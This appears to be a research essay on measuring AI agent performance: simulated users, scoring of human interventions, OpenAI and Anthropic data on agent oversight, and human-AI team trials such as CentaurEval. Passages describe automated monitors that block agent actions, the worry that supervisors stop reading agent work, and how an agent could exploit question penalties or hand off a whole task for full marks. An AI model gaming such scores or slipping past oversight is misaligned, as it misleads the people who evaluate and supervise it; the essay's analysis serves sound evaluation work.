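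Their transcripts show how differently GPT-4o and a person play the customer. In one task the customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o gave the details in full sentences and finished in three turns. The person took eight turns, typed fragments such as a name and a postcode, and was unsure which order it was. In another task the agent pulled up the wrong flight reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking.

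Not all of these habits raise the score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and had seven models play the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the customer model. They also checked whether each simulated customer followed its instructions, one of which was to wait until the agent asked before giving information. Breaking that instruction was the most common fault, but it lowered the agent's pass rate by only about 4 points on average. In successful conversations, however, customers who volunteered information did part of the agent's job, which the pass rate doesn't measure. The agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions in those conversations.

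So early disclosure probably doesn't inflate a strong agent's success, since the agent would have asked for the details anyway. Tolerance of mistakes and unusually exact instructions are more likely to inflate it. Jain and Sandhu's evidence is indirect, because they compared conversations where the fault happened to occur with others where it didn't, and no people took part.

Simulators can also make a test harder by playing the user badly. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, the pass rate fell by about 52 points when the simulated customer strayed from its goal, so a low score doesn't prove that the simulated user is realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that user models trained on real conversations substantially lower the apparent performance of AI assistants. Zhou and colleagues tested one such model, UserLM-8B, which sometimes began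 by introducing itself as the customer service agent. GPT-5.2 had a lower success rate with UserLM-8B and three other specialised simulators than with human users, which the researchers attributed to the simulators' poor instruction-following.

### The same agent with different customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study with an older agent, GPT-4o. On all 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of that difference is variation between runs, but a developer could report an improvement of several points after changing only the simulator.

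The comparison with people used 18 shop tasks. GPT-4o had already played both agent and customer in five runs of every task, and the 18 included three tasks at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. When US participants played the customer, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

The fair comparison for this 45.2% is the 50.0% simulated success rate that Seshadri and colleagues give for the same 18 tasks, a gap of about 5 points. That rate is 50% by construction, because the subset has three tasks at each of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. The 67.0% to 75.9% above come from all 115 tasks, which are easier on average than these 18, so comparing against them would make the gap look like 20 or 30 points.

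The agent's success rate also varied widely between groups of customers. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The difference between the dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but they recruited by race and dialect together, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. With participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success was between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

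### Where the two studies differ

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks done by people | 165, shop and airline | 18, shop only |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulators on the same tasks | up to 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Main finding | Most simulators inflate success | Simulators underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderate ones |

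The findings are compatible. In both studies the agent did better overall with simulators than with people, but an overall average can hide a few tasks where it did worse with simulators. Zhou and colleagues' calibration error wouldn't reveal those tasks either, because it measures the size of each gap but not its direction.

The underestimation on hard tasks is also less certain than it looks. On the three tasks where GPT-4o failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. If its true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). A group of tasks chosen because it failed every run will therefore include some where it was unlucky and would have done better on a second try with the same simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks with an instruction to be less polite, 11 changed difficulty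 level. The new instruction caused some of these changes, but levels based on five runs are clearly unstable.

Results from people playing customers can also be misleading. In 45 failed conversations with human participants, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures, compared with 40% in 45 failed conversations with simulators. Some participants presumably misread the card describing someone else's shopping, a mistake real customers can't make about their own orders. Role-play may therefore understate how well an agent would do with real customers. Zhou and colleagues dropped conversations that GPT-5 rated as poor role-play, which should reduce this problem but also removes some of the carelessness that real customers show.

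Both agents are now dated, and no study appears to have repeated the full comparison with new people and an agent released in 2026. Zhou and colleagues reran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and got a broadly similar ranking, but they compared the simulators with the old human conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller reused 483 of those conversations. Their method turns a recorded conversation into instructions for a simulator, which can then imitate the same customer with a newer agent. It reproduced success rates and failures better than other persona-based methods, although the original customers had been reacting to GPT-5.2. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) brought in 36 new people for 239 conversations, but used them to compare two ways of training an agent with simulated users.

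### What a patient customer rewards

Tests with a simulated user correct one fault of the solo tests by rewarding agents for asking questions. An agent that never asks Mei Davis what she wants can get the database into the right state only by luck. But the simulated customer answers the tenth question as patiently as the first, and the number of questions doesn't affect the score as long as the agent stays within the limit on actions.

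This kind of test rewards skill with a patient and consistent user. A high-scoring agent is good at collecting facts, applying a policy and recording the right change, but it gets no extra credit for calming an angry customer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotions to such tests, lists both τ-bench and τ²-bench as lacking them.

Customers' opinions also have little relation to the score. Zhou and colleagues' participants thought that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it marked as successes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can't see the database, so some of them were probably wrong about whether the task was done. But they are the best judges of efficiency and of how human the agent seemed, and their ratings of both were also nearly the same for passes and failures.

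### What simulation can support

Simulated users remain useful for comparing agents quickly and cheaply. In 2025, one run of all 279 tasks in τ²-bench cost about $40. Simulations can also expose faults that a single prompt would miss. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), some agents asked questions too vague to answer, while others received a correct answer and then forgot an earlier requirement.

Comparisons are safest when they hold across several simulators. *HAS-Bench* tested whether human participation improves a GPT-4.1 agent's results, using four different models to play the human. The gain varied in size but was always positive. *AppWorld-UL* reports little variation across simulators with a GPT-5.5 agent, and a manual check found only 4 wrong answers among 312 replies from the simulated user. Still, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the user raised one of the agent's scores from 39.2 to 44.5,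 enough to change the ranking of two closely matched agents.

A comparison of agents fails if the simulated user favours one of them, and current checks can miss this. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made simulated users give more favourable feedback to a selected agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three sets of simulator checks detected the bias. The risk is most obvious when one company's model plays both the user and one of the competing agents.

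### Checks before a claim about real users

Claiming that an agent "resolves 75% of customer requests" requires more evidence than ranking it against other agents. Testers should first confirm that the simulated customers followed their instructions, because the agent's score won't show whether they did. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, almost a quarter of the successful conversations contained a violation of the customer's instructions. *ARGUS* (2026) also found that weaker models playing the customer took shortcuts that often led to the correct final result.

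Then people have to take the simulator's place, working with the same agent on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating only a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject area and includes easy and hard ones, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. The report should also describe the participants. Given the gap that Seshadri and colleagues found between dialects, it should break the results down by group where the sample is large enough.

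If the developers use human conversations to improve the simulator, they need a separate set to test it. Improving it is also difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to vary its tone, reveal information gradually and show frustration after errors, it became less polite, as intended, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration got worse. The share of its turns containing a long dash, a habit typical of language models, rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people.

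The human sample also has to be large enough to support the claim. Suppose two agents succeed with 65% and 60% of real customers. With 100 human conversations for each agent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so the better agent could easily score lower. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes roughly 720 conversations per agent, although giving both agents the same tasks would lower that number somewhat. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 conversations, all with a single agent.

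## Counting human interventions

An intervention is any point in a task at which a person corrects, answers or redirects an agent, or takes over from it. In an office, somebody has to stop working to answer an agent's question, whereas a simulated customer answers every question without taking up anyone's time. If the agent finishes the job after an intervention, testers have to decide how much credit to give it, and their decision determines whether an agent that aims for a high score should ever ask for help.

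### Three ways to score a task done with help

When an agent completes a task with human help, testers can count it as a failure because the agent didn't do it alone, as a success because the job got done, or as a success with points deducted for the help. METR's time horizon in effect uses the first and strictest rule, since its agents have nobody to ask. In τ-bench, help doesn't lower the score as long as the agent stays within the limit on actions.

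Let p be the agent's chance of success alone and p′ its chance after asking a question. Let c be the cost of the question, as a fraction of the value of a finished task. The expected scores are:

| Rule | Score for working alone | Score for asking | Asking pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help counts as failure | p | 0 | never |
| Help is free | p | p′ | p′ > p |
| Help has a cost | p | p′ − c | p′ − p > c |

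The numbers here are invented to illustrate the rules. Suppose an agent's chance of success is p = 0.55 alone and p′ = 0.90 with help. If help counts as failure, asking lowers the expected score from 0.55 to 0, even though the person who wanted the job done would be much better off. If help carries no penalty, asking raises the expected score by 0.35. With a penalty of 0.10 per question, asking yields 0.80, still well above 0.55. With a penalty of 0.40, it yields 0.50, so the agent should carry on alone. The break-even penalty is 0.35.

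Those probabilities are averages, and an agent can do better by choosing when to ask. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks are clear, and the agent succeeds on 95% of them with or without help. The other 50 are missing a detail, and it succeeds on 15% of them alone and 85% after asking. The averages are still 0.55 and 0.90. Three agents with the same skills but different habits would get these expected scores out of 100:

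| Agent | Tasks finished | Questions | Help counts as failure | Help is free | Each question costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 55 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Asks only on unclear tasks | 90 | 50 | 47.5 | 90 | 85 |
| Asks on every task | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 80 |

Most employers would want the agent in the middle row. It comes first outright only when each question carries a penalty. With no penalty, it ties with an agent that asks 50 pointless questions, and under the strictest rule it ranks below an agent that guesses. It would still be the best choice at a penalty of 0.50, which is above the average break-even point, because a question raises the chance of success by 0.70 on the unclear tasks.

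### Setting the cost

An employer could estimate c from working time. If a finished task is worth $200 and a question takes ten minutes of a colleague's time at $90 an hour, the question costs $15, so c is 0.075. This estimate leaves out the time the colleague needs to get back to their own work.

An agent can exploit a fixed penalty per question. Five yes-or-no questions would lose it five times as many points as one request to write the difficult part of the program, although that request could take someone all afternoon. With no penalty for help, an agent could hand over the entire task and still get full marks. Deducting points for each minute of the person's time avoids both problems, but then the score depends partly on how fast that person works.

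The rules so far also treat a failed attempt as harmless. An agent that changes the wrong airline booking leaves the customer worse off than if it had done nothing. If a failure does damage L, measured in the same units as c, working alone is worth p − (1 − p)L and asking is worth p′ − (1 − p′)L − c. Asking then pays if

(p′ − p)(1 + L) > c

When a failure does as much harm as a success does good, L is 1 and the break-even cost in the first example doubles from 0.35 to 0.70. A benchmark that scores harmless and harmful failures alike as zero therefore undervalues questions, even if it assigns each one the correct cost.

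The time people spend on interventions also rises with the number of agents each person looks after. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its own researchers use agents, reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour as of mid-August. If each agent needed ten minutes of attention an hour, that would take up about half of a researcher's day, and six agents per person would take up all of it.

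### Benchmarks that leave something out

To find out whether an agent asks when it should, testers can remove a necessary detail from the task and give it to a simulated user. They need three scores: one with the full instructions (F), one with the incomplete instructions and nobody to ask (N), and one with the incomplete instructions and a user who can answer (Q). The share of the loss that the agent recovers by asking is

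(Q − N) / (F − N)

If an agent passes 60% of tasks with full instructions, 30% with a detail missing and 50% when it can ask for that detail, it recovers two-thirds of the loss by asking.

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) applied these three conditions to software repair. The simulated user had the full bug report, while the agent had a shortened one. Asking questions improved the results considerably, but the models, which date from 2024, had difficulty telling complete reports from incomplete ones.

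This difficulty matters because F, N and Q together can't detect it, since an agent that asks about everything can recover the whole loss. Testers also have to include tasks with complete instructions, where any question is unnecessary, and penalize questions or at least report how many the agent asked. A pass rate alone would not show, for instance, the extra turns the HAS-Bench airline agent needed when the human led.

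A question also has to be good enough to get a useful answer, and the agent has to use that answer. The agents in AppWorld-UL that asked vaguely, or forgot an earlier requirement after getting an answer, would incur c without the benefit of p′. Low recovery can therefore mean that an agent doesn't notice the gap, asks badly or can't use the reply. Testers have to read the conversations to tell which.

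### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

People were counting human takeovers before today's AI agents existed. California required companies testing self-driving cars with a safety driver on public roads to report their "disengagements" every year, meaning the times when the technology failed or the human had to take over to drive safely. The companies also reported the miles they drove, so anyone could rank them by miles per disengagement.

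The ranking treats a takeover as a failure, much as the strictest rule for agents does. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with equally good cars. The first tells its drivers to take the wheel whenever they have doubts, and they do so 20 times without a collision. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure the car needs help, which leads to 5 takeovers and one collision. The first company gets 500 miles per disengagement and the second gets 2,000, so the second ranks higher despite its collision. A company that wants to look good therefore has a reason to discourage early takeovers, even though they are safer.

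Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and they chose which roads to drive on. Quiet suburban streets produce fewer takeovers than a city centre. California collected collision reports separately, which helps to identify companies that keep their counts low by taking over too late. A count of human interventions in an agent's work similarly needs to be reported alongside how often the agent should have stopped and didn't.

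### OpenAI's research agents

The problem also arises in real work. In September, OpenAI described using an AI classifier to sort researchers' sessions with coding agents by how long the task would take a person, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range involved at least one human intervention.

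These success rates count a task as a success even if a human intervened. Suppose that, of 100 tasks in that range, 70 succeeded, 40 of them after an intervention. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's text gives no exact rates for this range. The success rate is 70% if the assisted successes count and 30% if they are treated as failures. The agents' success rate without help would lie between the two, assuming that no intervention made things worse. Some of the 40 would have succeeded anyway, because the researcher stepped in only to save time or after changing their mind about what they wanted.

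A rising success rate could reflect better agents, more help or better help. To separate these, OpenAI would have to run agents without human help on a random sample of tasks and compare the results with sessions in which researchers could step in. The phrase "one or more interventions" also covers both a one-word reply and an hour of repairs.

OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If there were 25 such sessions in addition to the 100 in the example, the success rate across all 125 could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. The excluded sessions may also differ from the rest, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis was sound. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and over the year they gave agents longer and more complex ones. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two tasks that would each take a person six hours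 can differ greatly in how well they suit an agent.

The figures leave out some of what people contributed, such as picking the task and deciding what to do with the result. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and OpenAI states that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The account supports the claim that researchers complete more difficult tasks with agents than they did in January, but it doesn't establish how many of those tasks the agents could complete unaided.

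### Why people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has more detail on the interventions themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed how people used its coding agent Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. It had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 human interruptions and for the agent's own stops in 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. The most common reasons were:

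| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was too slow, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
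| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons for interrupting make up 19% of the total, and none of them means the agent made a mistake. A test that counted every interruption as a failure would penalise the agent when a user changed the requirements halfway through. Even the 32% in the first row mixes corrections of the agent's errors with information the user had left out.

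The agent's own stops vary just as much in value. An agent that lacks a password it needs has no legitimate way to finish, so p is zero and asking is clearly right. Asking which of two workable approaches to take adds little to the chance of success, though the user may care which one they get. A single penalty for all questions would suit neither case well.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A sensible agent would ask more on harder tasks if it were less likely to succeed at them alone. But the frequency of questions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary. Judging whether a question was worthwhile requires estimating how the task would have gone without it.

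### Approvals and interruptions

Whether experienced users intervene more or less than beginners depends on what counts as an intervention. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval of all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%, so experienced users approved fewer actions by hand. But they interrupted in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

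If testers count approvals as interventions, a beginner who clicks "yes" 20 times has intervened 20 times, and an expert who lets the agent run and stops it once has intervened once. If they count only interruptions, the beginner has not intervened at all. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. The default setting probably also explains part of the trend, since new users get manual approval unless they turn it off.

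From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. It helps to have both figures, because fewer interventions would be bad news if success had dropped too. However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average per session, so they can't simply be combined into one score that subtracts human help from success.

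Outside Claude Code, Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so a low intervention count on a long task may mean only that there were too many steps to review.

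Anthropic therefore advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, and suggests asking whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Independent evidence is desirable because Anthropic sells the agents that such a rule would slow down. But its data support the narrower point that the number of approvals is a poor measure of how closely someone is supervising.

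### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that the index uses internal records, including Slack messages, to rate work on a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Levels AL1 and AL2 fall between no involvement and collaboration, which is AL3.

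| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

In August, 26% of the measured work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. "Leads" therefore refers to supervised work, and humans still closely directed most of the work.

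AL3 and AL4 differ largely in how much people intervene. A task can move up a level because the agent needs less direction or because the supervisor gives less. The record looks much the same whether a supervisor corrects nothing because the work is good or because they have stopped reading it. The index measures the share of work at each level rather than a success rate, so Claude "leading" a quarter of the work doesn't mean that it would succeed at a quarter of the work alone.

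Much of the supervision is automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked every action before it went ahead and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases a week reached a person. A count of human interventions would exclude every case in which the monitoring program stopped an agent.

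According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. Anthropic also promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

Outsiders still face limits on what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

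Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that would make an automation level easier to interpret. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. An intervention count can't measure that gap, because a fall in the count could mean either that agents need less oversight or that they get less. Two of the proposed measures would help tell these apart. One is how researchers divide their working time, which would also give testers a realistic value for c. The other is a retrospective review of how effective oversight has been. Chan and colleagues expect this review to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

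## Scoring the human–AI pair

A count of interventions shows how often a person stepped in, but not how much this improved the work. To measure the improvement, testers also need to know how well the person and the AI each do the same tasks alone. A full test of a human–AI pair therefore has three conditions, which give scores for the human alone (H), the AI alone (A) and the two together (T).

### Why two conditions are not enough

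*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts 33 guidelines from fields with a longer experimental tradition, such as medicine, psychology and economics. It defines these trials as randomized experiments that measure the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome, which in practice is mostly people's performance. Such a trial needs only two groups, people with the AI and people without it.

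A trial that compares people working alone with people working with the AI measures the human score (H) and the team score (T), and so the uplift. It can't establish synergy, because that also requires the AI's score alone (A). If radiologists score 70 alone and 80 with the AI, the pair is the best arrangement if the AI alone scores 60, but not if it scores 85. A larger trial would make the 70 and the 80 more precise but still wouldn't measure A.

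The word "uplift" adds to the confusion. The guidelines note that it implies improvement, although AI access can also make people perform worse, and that OpenAI has used it to mean the improvement from one model version to the next.

The third condition is often the easiest to run, because the AI needs no recruiting or random assignment and can attempt every task, several times if necessary. But the testers have to give it the same tasks, information, time limit and success rule as the pair. If the radiologist types the referral note into the system when she works with it, but the AI working alone gets only the image, then T − A partly measures the value of the note.

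### Assigning people to conditions

Random assignment is necessary because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. Suppose the radiologists who volunteer to use the AI would score 75 without it, the others would score 65, and the AI adds 5 points for everyone. The volunteers then score 80 with the AI and the rest score 65 without it. Comparing the two groups gives an uplift of 15 points, although the AI added only 5.

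In a small trial, chance can put most of the experts in one group. The guidelines therefore recommend measuring participants' expertise and experience with AI beforehand and balancing both across the groups. The rest of the set-up has to match too, so people without the AI should get the same screen with the AI features switched off, and graders should apply the same criteria to everyone's work without knowing who had the AI.

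Participants may also break the rules. If a fifth of the unaided radiologists secretly consult the AI, their group averages 72 instead of 70 and the uplift shrinks from 10 to 8. Removing them from the analysis could make the groups no longer comparable, because people who cheat may be weaker or more pressed for time than the rest. Under the guidelines, the main analysis keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to, and a second analysis estimates the effect on people who followed the instructions.

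### The same people or different people

Testers can compare two groups of people, or have each person work in both conditions. The second design needs far fewer participants, because differences in skill between people cancel out.

Suppose radiologists' skill varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, and one radiologist's score on a batch of images varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6. If 20 radiologists work with the AI and a different 20 work without it, the 95% margin of error on the uplift is about 6 points. If the same 20 work both ways, it is 3.7 points. Matching that precision with separate groups would take 56 radiologists in each, or 112 in total. These figures assume that the AI helps everyone equally. If it doesn't, testing the same people both ways has less of an advantage.

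When the same people work both with and without the AI, they learn between tasks. If everyone worked unaided first, any benefit of practice would look like a benefit of the AI. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with the AI and half without it. Suppose the AI adds 10 points and practice adds 4 to whichever task comes second. People who start unaided score 70 and then 84, a difference of 14. People who start with the AI score 80 and then 74, a difference of 6. The average of the two differences is 10, the AI's true effect.

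Counterbalancing fails if people learn more from one order than from the other. A programmer may pick up a technique from the AI and use it in the next unaided task. For example, the true uplift might be 10 points. If starting with the AI adds 6 points to the later unaided score, the measured difference for that group is 4. If starting unaided adds only 2 points to the later assisted score, the difference for the other group is 12. The average is 8, so the trial understates the uplift. Testers can check for this by analysing only what each person did first. This compares different people, so it is less precise, but it is free of learning effects.

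Nobody can solve the same puzzle afresh twice, so each person needs different tasks with and without the AI. The testers then have to rotate the tasks so that each task appears equally often in both conditions.

### CentaurEval's four conditions

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran all three conditions and a fourth in *CentaurEval*, a benchmark they presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

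The benchmark has 45 templates for programming tasks across three levels of difficulty and three jobs: software developer, machine-learning engineer and data scientist. A language model turns each template into concrete tasks by filling in a company, a set of numbers and the names of functions. One of the easy tasks is to count the whole numbers up to n that read the same forwards and backwards in binary. Since n can be a billion, checking every number is too slow, and a good solution has to construct the symmetrical ones directly. Hidden tests check both accuracy and speed, and a solution must pass them all.

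Luo and colleagues designed the templates to be hard for both the AI and people. They added unclear requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code and business rules to make the tasks harder for the AI. To slow people down, they included tedious code and algorithms that degree courses don't usually cover. Each task had a 60-minute limit.

The AI was GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4.

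| Condition | What happened | Tasks attempted | Pass rate | 95% interval | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Copilot worked from the task description, with up to 25 automatic retries | 450 | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% | 19.2% |
| AI with procedural help | A researcher repaired faults in the set-up only | 450 | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% | 30.1% |
| People alone | Copilot was absent from the editor | 90 | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% | 33.5% |
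| Together | People used Copilot however they liked | 90 | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% | 50.3% |

The researcher could give procedural help, such as installing a missing library that the AI had already listed or changing a network port that was in use, but could not comment on the solution. This help raised the number of passes from 3 to 13 out of 450, so the AI's failures had little to do with broken set-ups.

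The 45 participants each did four tasks, two alone and two with Copilot, in two sessions a day apart. Luo and colleagues balanced the order and rotated the tasks between conditions. Participants passed 17 of 90 attempts alone and 28 of 90 with Copilot, an increase of 12.2 percentage points.

These two scores can differ by more than chance even though their intervals overlap, because each interval treats its condition separately and includes the differences in skill between participants, which a same-person design removes. The appropriate test compares matched results. Luo and colleagues used a sign test, which ignores pairs with the same outcome and checks whether the rest favour one condition more often than chance would explain. The result was p = 0.00739. Thirteen pairs in favour of the AI and two against would produce both this value and the difference of 11 passes. On those counts, the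 95% interval for the uplift would run from about 4 to 20 points.

That is good evidence that the AI helped, though it misses the p < 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for novel claims. The paper recommends this stricter threshold because early studies in a new field set precedents and leave researchers many choices in the analysis.

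The results by difficulty are less reliable. With 30 attempts per level in each condition, people alone passed 11 easy tasks, 4 medium ones and 2 hard ones, and with the AI they passed 13, 8 and 7. Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration helps most on the hardest tasks and that the pair's performance stays stable as difficulty rises. The first conclusion rests on five additional passes, and the second is hard to reconcile with the pair's pass rate, which fell from 43.3% on easy tasks to 23.3% on hard ones.

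Participants and the AI exchanged an average of 57 to 70 turns per task, roughly one a minute. Afterwards, 23 of the 45 participants, including 12 of the 15 best performers, said that the AI had suggested a fundamentally different approach. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI has become a partner in reasoning. It is unclear whether the suggestions improved performance or strong programmers were better at getting useful suggestions from the AI.

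### A low AI score by selection

CentaurEval is one of the clearest published cases of synergy, but the AI's score was low partly because Luo and colleagues chose tasks that models rarely solved. They kept a template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most 1 of 20 trial versions, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most 1 of 10. Claude Sonnet 4 was then the AI in the main comparison, so its score of 0.67% mainly confirms that the filter worked.

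Suppose the hospital in the X-ray example applies such a filter and keeps only the 15 images that the AI misread. A drops from 85% to zero by construction. Working alone, the radiologist reads 10 of the 15 correctly, so H is 67%. Working with the AI, she still reads only 5 of those 10 correctly, so T is 33%. The gain over the AI alone rises from −5 to +33 points, although the radiologist and the AI are the same as before. The uplift falls from +10 to −33 points, because an AI that is always wrong about a fracture can only mislead her.

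Such a filter inflates T − A and tends to depress T − H. CentaurEval still found a positive uplift (T − H), which makes the uplift the more informative of its two gains. Programming differs from X-ray reading here because a failed program can contain usable parts. But the benchmark's design also partly builds in the uplift. Luo and colleagues' formal definition of a suitable task requires the AI to score near zero and the pair to outperform the person by a minimum margin, and they added the tedious code to make unaided work inefficient.

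The result shows that a person and an AI do better together on some tasks than either does alone. To learn how common such tasks are in a programmer's week, the testers would still have to sample tasks from real work, without regard to whether the AI fails them.

The same problem would affect any developer that advertised a model by how much the pair outscores the AI alone. T − A goes up when the pair improves, but also when the AI gets worse on its own. Similarly, recruiting people who score lower on their own can raise T − H. Publishing H, A and T themselves lets readers see whether either has happened.

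### Other limits of the result

Some of the tasks' difficulty came from their wording. In their appendix, Luo and colleagues summarise three sample tasks in a paragraph each, and explain that the originals are wordier to make them hard for language models to parse. Participants may therefore have helped partly by cutting through the padding. But real requirements are often long and muddled, and participants rated the tasks' realism at 4.07 out of 5. A fifth condition, in which the AI received the short summary, would show how much of the human contribution was restating the problem.

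The all-or-nothing pass rate also exaggerates the gap between people and the AI, and makes the AI look nearly useless by itself. With procedural help, the AI passed 30.1% of the individual tests on average, close to the 33.5% that people passed alone. The pair passed 50.3%, 17 points more than people alone and 20 points more than the AI, so the synergy doesn't depend on the strict scoring.

The AI worked on a fixed set of 450 tasks, while participants got new ones generated from the same templates. Two experts reviewed the task system's output for consistent difficulty, and differences between the versions can't plausibly explain a gap as wide as 0.67% to 31.11%. It is less clear whether learning between tasks affected the results. Luo and colleagues asked participants whether earlier tasks had influenced later ones, and most thought not. People can't reliably notice such effects in themselves,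 so comparing first sessions would have been a better check.

The participants were students and recent graduates aged 19 to 26, all East Asian and all regular users of coding agents. They received $40 for three to four hours of work. Experienced engineers would probably have a higher H, and it isn't obvious whether they would gain more or less from the AI.

The guidelines include a template for reporting a trial's result that requires stating such limits. In that form, CentaurEval found roughly that, among 45 computing students and recent graduates working on programming tasks chosen because AI models failed them, access to Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4 raised the pass rate by 12.2 percentage points over two sessions, compared with no AI. Claims about other people, tasks, tools or longer periods need more evidence.

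### When the need for collaboration expires

The models date from July 2025 or earlier. Besides Claude Sonnet 4, Luo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro without human partners. The best of them reached 4.22% with ten attempts and procedural help. The version of Copilot they used did not include GPT-5 or o3. They acknowledge that the need for collaboration depends on the model, so tasks that required a person in 2025 may not require one later. METR's time horizons show that coding agents have improved quickly since then.

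Anyone can get a new A by running a new model on the 450 published tasks, but a new T requires new participants. The old T of 31.11% comes from people working with Claude Sonnet 4, so comparing it with a later model's A wouldn't show whether people help or hinder that model. If the later model passed 40% of the tasks alone, the pair might score 35% or 60%, and finding out would take a new experiment.

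### Workflows already in use

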